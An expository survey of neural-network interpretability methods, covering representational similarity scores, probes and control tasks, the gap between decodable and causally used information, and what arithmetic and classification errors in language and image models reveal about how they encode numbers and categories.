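Braun and colleagues conclude that networks can have similar representations without similar functions, and vice versa. Almudévar and Ortega, however, prove that similar representations imply similar functions. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two papers define representational and functional similarity differently.

Braun and colleagues define a network's function as what it actually outputs. Two networks could have exactly the same season codes, and so matching hidden tables, but different functions because the last layer of one outputs whether it is winter and the last layer of the other outputs whether it is summer. Almudévar and Ortega call two sets of codes functionally similar for a task if neither contains anything useful about the task that the other lacks. The two sets of season codes meet this definition because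 a suitable last layer could produce either output from either set, whatever the existing last layers do.

The meaning of "representational similarity" also varies. In Braun and colleagues' study it means matching tables. Almudévar and Ortega instead require that one can reconstruct each set of codes from the other, using maps from a chosen family. The original season square accounts for 60% of the variation in the stretched version if the family contains only rotations and uniform scaling, and 100% if it contains all linear maps. So whether the pair that scored 0.09 on RSA counts as perfectly similar depends on the family.

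To prove this, suppose a map $s$ turns the first network's codes into the second's without loss, and $f$ is a last layer that solves some task from the second network's codes. Then $f(s(\cdot))$ solves the same task from the first network's codes. The same argument works with the networks swapped, provided that the family of permitted last layers includes such combinations. The converse fails because a task may need only part of a code. For example, two networks may both distinguish cats from dogs perfectly, yet differ in all the information their codes contain about the background.

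"Usable information" is the amount by which a code reduces uncertainty about something for a given family of decoders, such as those limited to straight boundaries. In practice, researchers estimate it by stitching: they train a small map from the first half of one network to the second half of another and measure how well the combined network performs. Almudévar and Ortega show that one needs to stitch in both directions. A layer's input can always stand in for its output, because the layer itself supplies the map, but the output may have lost information that can't be recovered.

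Across 12,459 pairs of layers in image classifiers, the chance that a stitched hybrid kept more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also met that threshold. The experiments included no transformers, so the numbers may not hold for language models.

The guarantee also applies only to a perfect match. A CKA of 0.7, or even 0.95, leaves some of the variation unexplained, and we can't tell from the theorem how much of the computation might lie in that part.

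### Features that take up more room than their share

The scores may hide a great deal. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two independent properties of a string of binary inputs. One was easy, needing only a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other was hard and highly non-linear. The network reported both without error, even on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, where the same kind of simple readout could recover either property, the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variation in the codes and the hard one for about 5%.

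Similarity scores magnify this gap, because inner products grow with the square of a feature's size and CKA squares them again. For example, a network can perform both tasks equally well with codes that contain only these two features, in the proportions 50 to 5. Its CKA is then 0.995 with a network that has only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that has only the hard feature.

Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern with RSA in trained networks. Networks that did both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to those that did only the easy one and very different from those that did only the hard one. In another experiment, networks that had learned the same set of hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks that had learned easier tasks from the same inputs.

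One cause is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the activation space. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The other cause is that a network can represent a hard feature in several ways. For the rule "one input or the other, but not both", it can draw the intermediate boundaries in different ways, each of which discards different information, so no map can fully convert one version into another. Two networks may therefore both follow the rule but place most pairs of inputs at different distances. The biases also appear in transformers and under various training methods, including penalties on the weights.

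One could argue that this isn't a bias, since the features do differ and a larger code takes a larger push to change. Lampinen and colleagues accept much of this, but they object to inferring that a feature matters most for the computation because it explains most of the variation. Ignoring how much each feature varies wouldn't solve the problem. In their network, all but two directions were irrelevant to the output, so a measure that counted every direction equally would mostly compare noise.

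Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted data. Each step produces a new encrypted result, so the codes look meaningless throughout even though the calculation is orderly. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most practical uses, and the need for efficiency may also push neural networks towards simpler formats.

The findings suggest that the agreement among the 23 language models may be less impressive than it looks. Models of every kind may share easy features, such as a word's broad topic, and these may dominate the tables whether or not the models rely on them most. The link with MMLU scores counts somewhat against this explanation, because one would expect weak models to learn the easy features too. The question remains open because nobody has divided the shared part of the tables into easy and hard features.

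Intervening on the codes helps only partly, because researchers tend to choose what to change by looking for the directions that vary most. An experiment can therefore confirm that a large feature matters but miss a small one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of what the system does and checking whether the known features account for all of it. In their network, this check would show that the easy feature couldn't explain the hard task. But a language model does too many things for anyone to describe them all.

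## Probes: what can be read from activations

Similarity scores mix everything that two sets of codes contain. With a probe, researchers can look for one property at a time. They run a network on many inputs, record an activation for each, and label it with the property's value. They then fit a small model to predict the label from the activation, without changing the network's weights, and test this probe on activations they held back. The test is essential because, in a space with more dimensions than training items, a linear classifier can nearly always sort those items into any groups, even random ones.

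In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had the small open model Gemma 2 2B solve 800 additions such as "327+471=". They recorded the model's activation at the equals sign and labelled it with the first digit of the answer the model then gave. They fitted four kinds of probe to 70% of the additions and tested them on the rest.

### Straight-line and circular readouts

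Each kind of probe can read some formats and not others, so choosing a probe means adopting a hypothesis about the format. The simplest one that Sun and colleagues used was a linear regression, which reads the digit as a position along one direction and rounds it to the nearest whole number:

$$\hat y = w^\top x + b.$$

A circular probe uses two directions. It maps the activation for digit $t$ as close as possible to the point $[\cos(2\pi t/b), \sin(2\pi t/b)]$ on a circle, with $b = 10$, then converts the angle of the mapped point back into a digit. The digits 0 and 9, which are nine units apart on a straight line, are as close together on the circle as 4 and 5.

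Suppose the codes for the ten digits really do lie at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. The best possible straight-line readout is then $4.5 - \cos(36°t) - 3.08\sin(36°t)$, which gives these answers:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line readout | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The readout gives the same value for 0 and 4, and the same value for 5 and 9, because a linear readout of a circle takes most of its values at two different points. After ordinary rounding, it gives the correct digit only for 4. Its outputs still have a correlation of 0.80 with the true digits, so someone who looked only at the correlation might conclude that the probe works well.

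In Gemma, the linear regression did poorly at every layer, while the circular probe reached about 92% in the last few. A small neural network and logistic regression did equally well. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that gives each digit its own direction and picks the digit with the highest score. It works on a circle because each of the ten points lies furthest out in its own direction. The term "linear probe" can therefore refer to linear regression, which fails on a circle, or to logistic regression, which works.

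The circular probe's success is weak evidence for a circular code, though Sun and colleagues take it as support for one. The probe would also succeed if each digit had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, because it could map each direction to the right point on its circle. The linear regression's failure is more informative, since a linear regression could also have read perpendicular codes. But its output has to be within half a unit of the right digit, so noise may have contributed to the failure.

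Levy and Geva fitted circular probes for the digits of a number in different bases, using 1,800 numbers for fitting and another 200 for testing. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, they did so for at most 20%. A probe using a single circle for all 2,000 values was right less than 1% of the time. Small bases are at a disadvantage because they need more digits. A number near 2,000 has eleven binary digits, and getting each one right 85% of the time would give only 17% overall. But bases 9 and 11 also did much worse than base 10, even though they need about as many digits.

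Choosing a probe also means assuming where the information is. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations across its written reasoning. A linear probe that read one position at a time reached 32% accuracy, but a probe that could combine positions reached 88%.

### Probes made of sine waves

Models may encode numbers more accurately than general-purpose tools suggest. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that turns an activation into a set of features $z_j$ and pairs each feature with one sine wave. The score for the number $r$ is

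$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_j a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j r)\, z_j,$$

and the probe learns the size, phase and frequency of each wave. Because the waves run through all the numbers from 0 to 999, the probe can recognise a number that was absent from its training data. Across six models, accuracy on such numbers was above 90% at most layers.

The text used to train a probe also affects how well it works on other kinds of text. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted to numbers in ordinary prose worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes fitted to arithmetic prompts did not work well on prose.

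Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover the earlier tokens of multi-token numbers from the activation at the last token. Their probe identified the second-to-last token 99% of the time. TunedLens, a general tool that translates activations into predictions of the next token, reached about 50% at best. They attribute the gap to the sinusoidal format, but part of it may arise because they trained their probe to recover earlier tokens, whereas TunedLens learns to predict the next one.

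Their test on weekdays is better evidence for a circular code than a successful circular probe alone. They fitted the probe to six days and tested whether it could identify the seventh, which would be impossible if each day had an unrelated direction. It succeeded for six of the seven days in every model, and for 11 of the 12 months. These are their best scores on the held-out items, so they are somewhat optimistic. The probe always failed on the first item in the list, Monday or January. When they reversed the list, it failed on Sunday or December instead, so the problem seems to be how the probe handles the value zero.

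### A spike without separable groups

Repeating patterns in number codes are almost universal, whether or not a probe can read anything from them. Fu and colleagues treated the embeddings $e(n)$ of the numbers 0 to 999 as a signal and used a Fourier transform to measure its power at each period $T$:

$$P(T) = \frac{1}{1000}\left(\Big\|\sum_n e(n)\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\sum_n e(n)\sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\|^2\right).$$

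The power spikes at $T = 10$, for example, if the codes contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. Researchers found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. The same spikes appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

They then trained logistic regression probes to predict a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, which for 10 is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's $\kappa$, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect accuracy. Probes on a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 96 for period 2 and 85 for period 10. Those on Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, scored 95 and 78. Probes on the LSTM stayed at chance, even though its pattern at period 10 was stronger.

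A Fourier transform can reveal a difference between even and odd numbers that is too small for a classifier to use reliably. Suppose the code for each number is a single value, 0.1 for even numbers and −0.1 for odd ones, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The Fourier transform adds up the small difference over a thousand numbers, so the power at period 2 is on average eleven times the power at other periods. But a classifier must label each number from its own code alone, so even the best possible classifier is right only 54% of the time.

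Fu and colleagues prove that the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics, divided by the number of codes, equals the variance between the average codes of the $T$ groups. If that power is zero, the averages are equal and logistic regression can't learn to tell the groups apart. They state that this is true of all linear classifiers, which is too strong. For example, if one group has the values −3, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 3, −1, −1 and −1, both average zero, but a boundary at zero classifies six of the eight values correctly.

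The spread within each group matters as much as the distance between averages. For a direction $v$, the relevant ratio is

$$\frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v},$$

where $S_B$ describes how the group averages vary and $S_W$ how the codes vary within the groups. The LSTM's best ratio was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. The Fourier power doesn't reveal this, because it adds up all the dimensions and so hides whether the pattern lies in the same directions as the other variation.

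These embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so a linear classifier could probably separate all 1,000 numbers into any groups, even in the LSTM. In the transformer, unlike the LSTM, a boundary fitted to 900 of the numbers also works for the other 100.

### What makes the groups separable

Fu and colleagues traced the separable groups to particular signals in the training text. They retrained the transformer on altered versions of the same text, or restricted how much of it the model could see at once. The spikes survived every change, but the probe scores for the last digit fell:

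| Change to training | Score ($\kappa$) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | chance |

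The words around a number therefore reveal much about its last digit, and other numbers nearby add more. This fits the co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues, but co-occurrence isn't enough on its own, since the LSTM learned from the same unaltered text and still failed. When Fu and colleagues gave it a residual stream like a transformer's, its score rose to 85 for period 2 and 39 for period 10. The training algorithm mattered less. Switching it lowered the transformer's score for period 10 from 85 to 72 but slightly raised the score of another design.

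Training on arithmetic can also produce periodic number codes. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, with tokens of up to three digits. A nine-digit sum takes three tokens. Each is the last three digits of the sum of two input tokens plus any carry, so the model has to work with remainders after dividing by 1,000. The resulting codes gave near-perfect probe scores for periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, the model didn't need these remainders, and the scores stayed near chance. A circular probe read the last digit with 84% accuracy when sums took several tokens and 11% when they took one.

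Eight published models, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, all scored close to 100 for periods 2, 5 and 10. For period 7, which has no special role in decimal notation, only DeepSeek-V3 scored well, at 84.

It is less clear whether separable groups help a model calculate. The transformer trained on unaltered text later learned long addition faster than the one trained on random numbers. But training on random numbers would also have kept the second model from learning much else about numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separable groups.

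### Distances between labelled groups

The results of a probe depend partly on how researchers train it. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) reported that the same classifier's accuracy could vary by about eight percentage points between training runs. It proposed measuring the arrangement of the labelled codes directly. The method starts with each example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two clusters with the same label, unless the result would overlap a cluster with another label. It then measures the gap between two clusters as the widest margin that a linear classifier can put between them. The method therefore still involves fitting a linear classifier, but it does not rely on one probe's accuracy.

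They applied the method to BERT, an early transformer, on five language tasks. For each task, they divided the range of distances into three equal parts, and counted how many errors of the best trained classifier fell on pairs of labels in each part. More than 93% of errors fell in the closest part every time. That part also contained many of the pairs, so the right comparison is with its share of them:

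| Task | Share of label pairs in the closest part | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Role of a preposition | 54% | 97.2% |
| Function of a preposition | 42% | 96.9% |
| Part of speech | 75% | 99.2% |
| Relation between two nouns | 44% | 93.2% |
| Grammatical link between two words | 86% | 99.97% |

The excess is large for the two preposition tasks and the noun task, but modest for grammatical links. Label frequency could explain some of it. Adding examples to a cluster can enlarge it but never shrink it, so common labels tend to have smaller gaps between them, and they also give the classifier more chances to make mistakes. The results fit the idea that readers confuse nearby codes, but the reader here was a classifier that the researchers added, so the errors are not BERT's.

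### Control tasks and what they control for

Even a high score on held-out examples can mislead. A word's part of speech depends largely on which word it is, so a probe could score well by recognising individual words and memorising their usual tags. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

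A linear probe on the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its 0.1-point advantage on real parts of speech may come from better memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

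Control accuracy, a probe's accuracy on random tags, depends on the codes as well as the probe, because a code that identifies a word also determines the word's random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this problem after its own method scored 74% on random tags. That score made the method look like the least selective probe, but other tests suggested the opposite.

Selectivity can be meaningless when the control doesn't suit the task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, argues that no control task is needed if the test words are absent from the training set, because memorising words then doesn't help. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) computed selectivity for such a split. The control scores were negative, so subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.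 For properties that depend more on the sentence than the word, such as how far a word is from the one it grammatically depends on, selectivity was negative throughout training because memorising random tags was easier than the real task.

A better approach is to work out how a probe could score well in a particular experiment without detecting what it is meant to detect, and control for that. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well from position alone. To control for this, the paper also trained probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, and all 50 original probes did better than these. *Excess Separability*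 (2026), which looks for signs that a model has already seen a set of test questions, compares its probe with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between those questions and a comparison set.

Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a BERT with random weights could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The activations did contain this information, as in the random network that Kutluozen and colleagues tested, so researchers can't credit training with everything a probe finds. The effects found by probes on trained networks looked substantially smaller when compared with this baseline.

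*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses probing by predicting activations from properties such as word identity and grammatical category. This can help separate properties that occur together, because researchers can check whether grammatical category explains anything about the activation that word identity does not.

### Readable but not necessarily used

None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe reads. Sun and colleagues trained the same probes to predict the correct first digit instead of the one the model gave. Accuracy again exceeded 90% in late layers, although the model's digit was wrong in half of the problems. A probe that read only the digit the model was about to give would have been right about half the time.

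The probe might have added the input numbers itself instead of reading the sum from the activations. To check, Sun and colleagues probed layer 5, where they could already read the digits of both inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the sum still did badly in early layers, so having the inputs wasn't enough for a probe to compute it. They conclude that the later activations contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probe refines and the model may not fully use.

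When the correct answer can be read from a model's activations but the model outputs a wrong one, the information may still have reached the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers. The model always scores the first answer 0, and scores the second −1 when it is correct and −2 when it isn't. The first answer always has the higher score, but the correct answer can still be identified from the second answer's score.

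Interventions can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. Probes could read nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions the probes used did not reduce accuracy in those versions. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4.

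Further experiments suggested that the same directions help to set where attention goes, so we can't conclude that these networks ignore depth. Removing some directions may also leave a copy of the information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this general objection in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify features, then ranked them separately by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's answer. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing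 random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. Some gap was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the first group partly for its influence on the answer.

Information can affect a model's answer even where a probe hardly detects it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

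## Errors: which items models mistake for one another

Zhou and Srikumar counted the errors of classifiers they added to BERT. A model's own wrong answers don't depend on such classifiers, so they are separate evidence about how the model arranges its codes. Most of this evidence comes from arithmetic, where the right answer is certain and there are several ways to measure how far off a wrong answer is.

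Suppose the right answer to a sum is 833. If a model represents numbers by their size, with some noise, most of its errors should be near misses such as 831 or 834. If it has a separate code for each digit, noise in one code should affect only that digit, which makes errors such as 823 and 633 likely, even though 633 is off by 200.

### Errors in single digits

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, whereas only about one in ten would be if errors were spread smoothly around the right value. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors changed a single digit, often not the last one. Chance can't explain this, because only 27 of the 999 possible wrong answers differ from the right one in a single digit. Llama 3 has one token for every number up to 999, so the pattern can't come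 from writing the digits one by one and getting one wrong.

The model also had to say which of two numbers was larger, in pairs that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. If it encoded numbers by size, it should make the most errors when only the units differ, because those numbers are closest in value. It was wrong for 6% of these pairs, 3% of pairs that differed in the tens and 8% of pairs that differed in the hundreds.

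The circular probes are consistent with this, since they recover single digits far more reliably than whole values in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva edited them. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3, they reversed the two coordinates of one digit's circle, which moves the digit to the opposite side, five steps away. Flipping the tens digit of 375 should therefore produce 325.

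| Digit edited | Exact intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

An answer counted as close if, for example, the edited digit changed but was off by one. This standard is looser for the hundreds digit, where a random number would fall within 100 of the target about 19% of the time. For the tens digit, a random number would fall within 10 of the target only about 2% of the time, so a 50% success rate is good evidence that the edit moves the number roughly as intended. Editing along a straight line instead of a circle gave the exact number in less than 1% of cases.

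But at least 85% of the edits did not produce the exact number. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other codes for the same number, or that some information had moved to later positions before layer 3. They also had to multiply the reversed coordinates by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. This put the edited activations well outside the normal range, and a change that large could have effects that ordinary digit codes don't.

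The sums also don't determine the shape of the code. Ten perpendicular directions for each digit would produce single-digit errors just as a circle would. But if the code is a circle, models should also mistake a digit for its neighbour more often than for the digit opposite.

The detailed results are from 2024 and cover two models of modest size, and the edit was made only to Llama. In a smaller test of GPT-4o on sums of 15 numbers, most errors were also multiples of 10.

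### Carries and shifted columns

A model can make an error of exactly 10 even if its digit code is sound. In a sum of seven numbers, the units column can total up to 63, so the carry into the tens column ranges from 0 to 6. If the model gets the carry wrong by one, the units digit is still right and the answer is off by 10.

A single missed carry can also change several digits at once, as when a model answers 492 instead of 502. Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B 319,972 additions with totals below 1,000, and it got 3,329 wrong. Nearly all of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit and 66% had the wrong tens digit, so most had at least two wrong digits, unlike Llama's. But the units digit was right in 84% of the wrong answers, so those errors were multiples of 10.

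The best evidence for carrying errors comes from *The Shape of Addition*, in which Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to estimate each carry before it writes the columns that produce it. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Measured in hundreds, they come to 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

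Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity with some noise and then rounds down. Their model is much like the earlier noise model for codes, with whole numbers as the boundaries. If $\delta$ is the part after the decimal point and $\sigma$ the size of the noise, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

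The noise level estimated from the data was about 0.05. At that level, a quantity of 0.97 leads to a wrong carry about 27% of the time, 0.90 about 2% of the time, and 1.51 practically never. Off-by-one errors peaked near whole numbers, as predicted, and the curve accounted for 80% of the variation in their rate.

Probes on the last layer suggest that the model makes most of its mistakes in working out the carry, even when it has added the column correctly. When Wen and colleagues combined a probe's reading of the column sum with the true carry, they got 96.0% of digits right. When they combined the true column sum with a probe's reading of the carry, they got 90.5%.

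A model can also read every digit correctly and still get almost every digit of the answer wrong. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. One common mistake was to add the numbers as if one of them were shifted. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. Shifted columns and wrong carries in borderline cases explained 87.9% of errors by the 2025 models Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because it splits long numbers into three-digit tokens. In these cases, the number of wrong digits is better evidence about the procedure than about the digit codes.

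Multiplication errors in one family of models are harder to explain by carrying. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one. Random guessing would give 44.4%, because four of the nine wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. If the model coded the ten digits only as a single circle, the rate should be below chance, since each digit's neighbours have the opposite parity. The errors would make more sense if the model had a separate code for parity, like the pattern of period 2 that Fu and colleagues found in number embeddings. But the model might instead calculate parity separately, and Bolton and colleagues did not look at its activations.

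The effect doesn't hold for every model. The rate was 69.5% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model, but near chance in a Llama model (45.2%) and a Gemma model (44.0%). Those two models also got most of the answers wrong, so they may have been guessing too often for a pattern to appear.

### Numbers as quantities and as text

Models also mix up the size of a number with its spelling when the task involves no arithmetic. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, a million comparisons per model.

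They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The edit distance is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other, so 100 and 200 are one edit apart. The numerical distance is, in effect,

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)},$$

which depends on the ratio of the two numbers. By this measure, 100 and 200 are as far apart as 400 and 800. Together, the two distances accounted for an average of 73% of the variation in the ratings. Numerical distance alone accounted for 61% and edit distance alone for 21%. These shares overlap, because numbers with the same first digit often have similar sizes too.

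The balance between edit distance and numerical distance changed with the context. When the prompt put each number inside "int()", a programmer's notation for a whole number, edit distance alone accounted for 16% and numerical distance for 65%. With "str()", the notation for text, the figures were 31% and 41%. Both distances still had an influence under either label. The balance therefore seems to depend partly on how the model treats the number, which a single fixed table of distances could not capture.

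Marjieh and colleagues also found both distances inside Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one linear probe to predict numerical distance from the activation at the end of the prompt, and another to predict edit distance. The first probe's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The second probe's output correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. Some of this mixing is unavoidable because the two measures are related.

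To test whether the mixture affects decisions, they described a laboratory that needs a compound at about 785 parts per million but has only test tubes at 685 and 791. The 791 tube is much closer to the target, but 685 shares more digits with it. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such cases, Llama-3.1-70B in 11% and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 47% of the time, which is close to guessing. Those errors could come from confusion about long numbers as much as from a bias towards shared digits. Testing wrong options that share no digits with the target would separate the two explanations.

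The similarity ratings also predicted these decisions poorly. Edit distance alone accounted for 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and 11% in Llama-3.1-70B's, yet Llama made far more mistakes with the test tubes. A model's similarity ratings may therefore be of little use for predicting which items it will confuse in a practical task.

Embedding models turn a passage of text into a single list of numbers, so that software can search for passages with similar meanings. When the text contains numbers, similarity between embeddings tends to follow the numbers' characters more closely than their size, which is the opposite of what one would want for measurements. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, September 2026) tested 24 models on 50 random integers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000, and found this pattern in 19 of them, though some of the margins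 were small. The result was clearer for pairs of integers, where all 24 models showed the pattern.

Google's EmbeddingGemma had the widest gap between how closely its similarities between measurements followed their text and how closely they followed their size. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and 0 means no relation, it scored 0.52 for text and 0.03 for size. Two popular models represented 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres.

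Opitz and Michail tried reweighting the embeddings by training a linear probe on the differences between pairs, but the average match with physical distance rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. They conclude that the weak match isn't just a matter of calibration. However, a linear probe would also have trouble if the embeddings represented each digit on a separate circle, so they could contain more information about size than the probe recovered.

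### When confusion runs one way

People and networks often mistake A for B more than the reverse, which distance alone can't explain. One possible reason is response bias, a tendency to favour some answers whatever the input. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of items $i$ and $j$, the same in both directions, and $b_j$ the bias towards answering $j$. A simple model gives the chance of answering $j$ to item $i$ as

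$$p_{ij} = \frac{b_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_k b_k\, s_{ik}}.$$

Suppose there are only two items, with a similarity of 0.2 to each other and 1 to themselves, and the bias towards B is three times the bias towards A. Then the system mistakes A for B 37.5% of the time and B for A 6.25% of the time. Shepard's formula for turning confusions into similarities cancels the biases and recovers the similarity of 0.2, which averaging the two error rates would not do. But this works only when response bias causes the asymmetry.

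Unequal noise has a similar effect. Two perpendicular codes of length 1, A and B, are 1.414 apart. If the noise is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, a reader that chooses the nearer code mistakes A for B 19% of the time and B for A 4% of the time.

How often one item is mistaken for another also depends on the other items. In the row of weekdays from Monday to Sunday, with steps of 1 and equal noise of size 1, Tuesday is mistaken for Monday 31% of the time, but Monday is mistaken for Tuesday only 24% of the time. A code for Tuesday that noise moves past Monday is still read as Monday, because no day comes before it in the row, while a code for Monday that moves far enough past Tuesday is read as Wednesday or a later day.

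*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compares this asymmetry in people and image classifiers. The human data came from about 83,000 existing trials in which people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. Each picture had one of 12 kinds of distortion, such as blurring or added noise. The networks included three standard classifiers and others trained on distorted pictures.

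For each pair of categories, Caglar and colleagues compared how often the first was mistaken for the second with how often the second was mistaken for the first. The two rates differed for 71% of pairs in people and 54% in networks, but where they differed, the average gap was 4.2 percentage points in people and 14.1 in networks.

The difference in strength is better supported than the difference in the share of asymmetric pairs. Every person with enough trials to measure averaged between 2.4 and 4.3 points, while the standard classifiers and the networks trained on a broad range of distortions averaged 12 to 15. The share of asymmetric pairs depends heavily on the amount of data, because even a tiny difference counts as an asymmetry. Cutting the pooled human data to the number of trials one person had completed lowered the share to about 33%.

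The same contrast appeared in 15 newer models, including vision transformers. But in that comparison people had about four times as many trials per category as each model. Having more trials makes asymmetries look more widespread and weaker, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

Some networks show only weak asymmetry. The average difference was 3.0 points in networks trained on a single kind of distortion and 2.5 points in those trained on mixtures of noise, about as small as in people. But the networks' asymmetries were less widespread than people's, so this training did not reproduce the human pattern.

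The standard networks tended to assign many pictures to a few categories, and those categories changed with the distortion. ResNet-152 often answered "dog" with one distortion, and "bottle", "chair" or "clock" when only fine detail remained. A fixed response bias would instead favour the same answers under every distortion. Perhaps each distortion shifts the codes for many pictures towards the same category, much as the surrounding text shifts all the weekday codes together. Caglar and colleagues studied only the networks' answers, so they could not test this.

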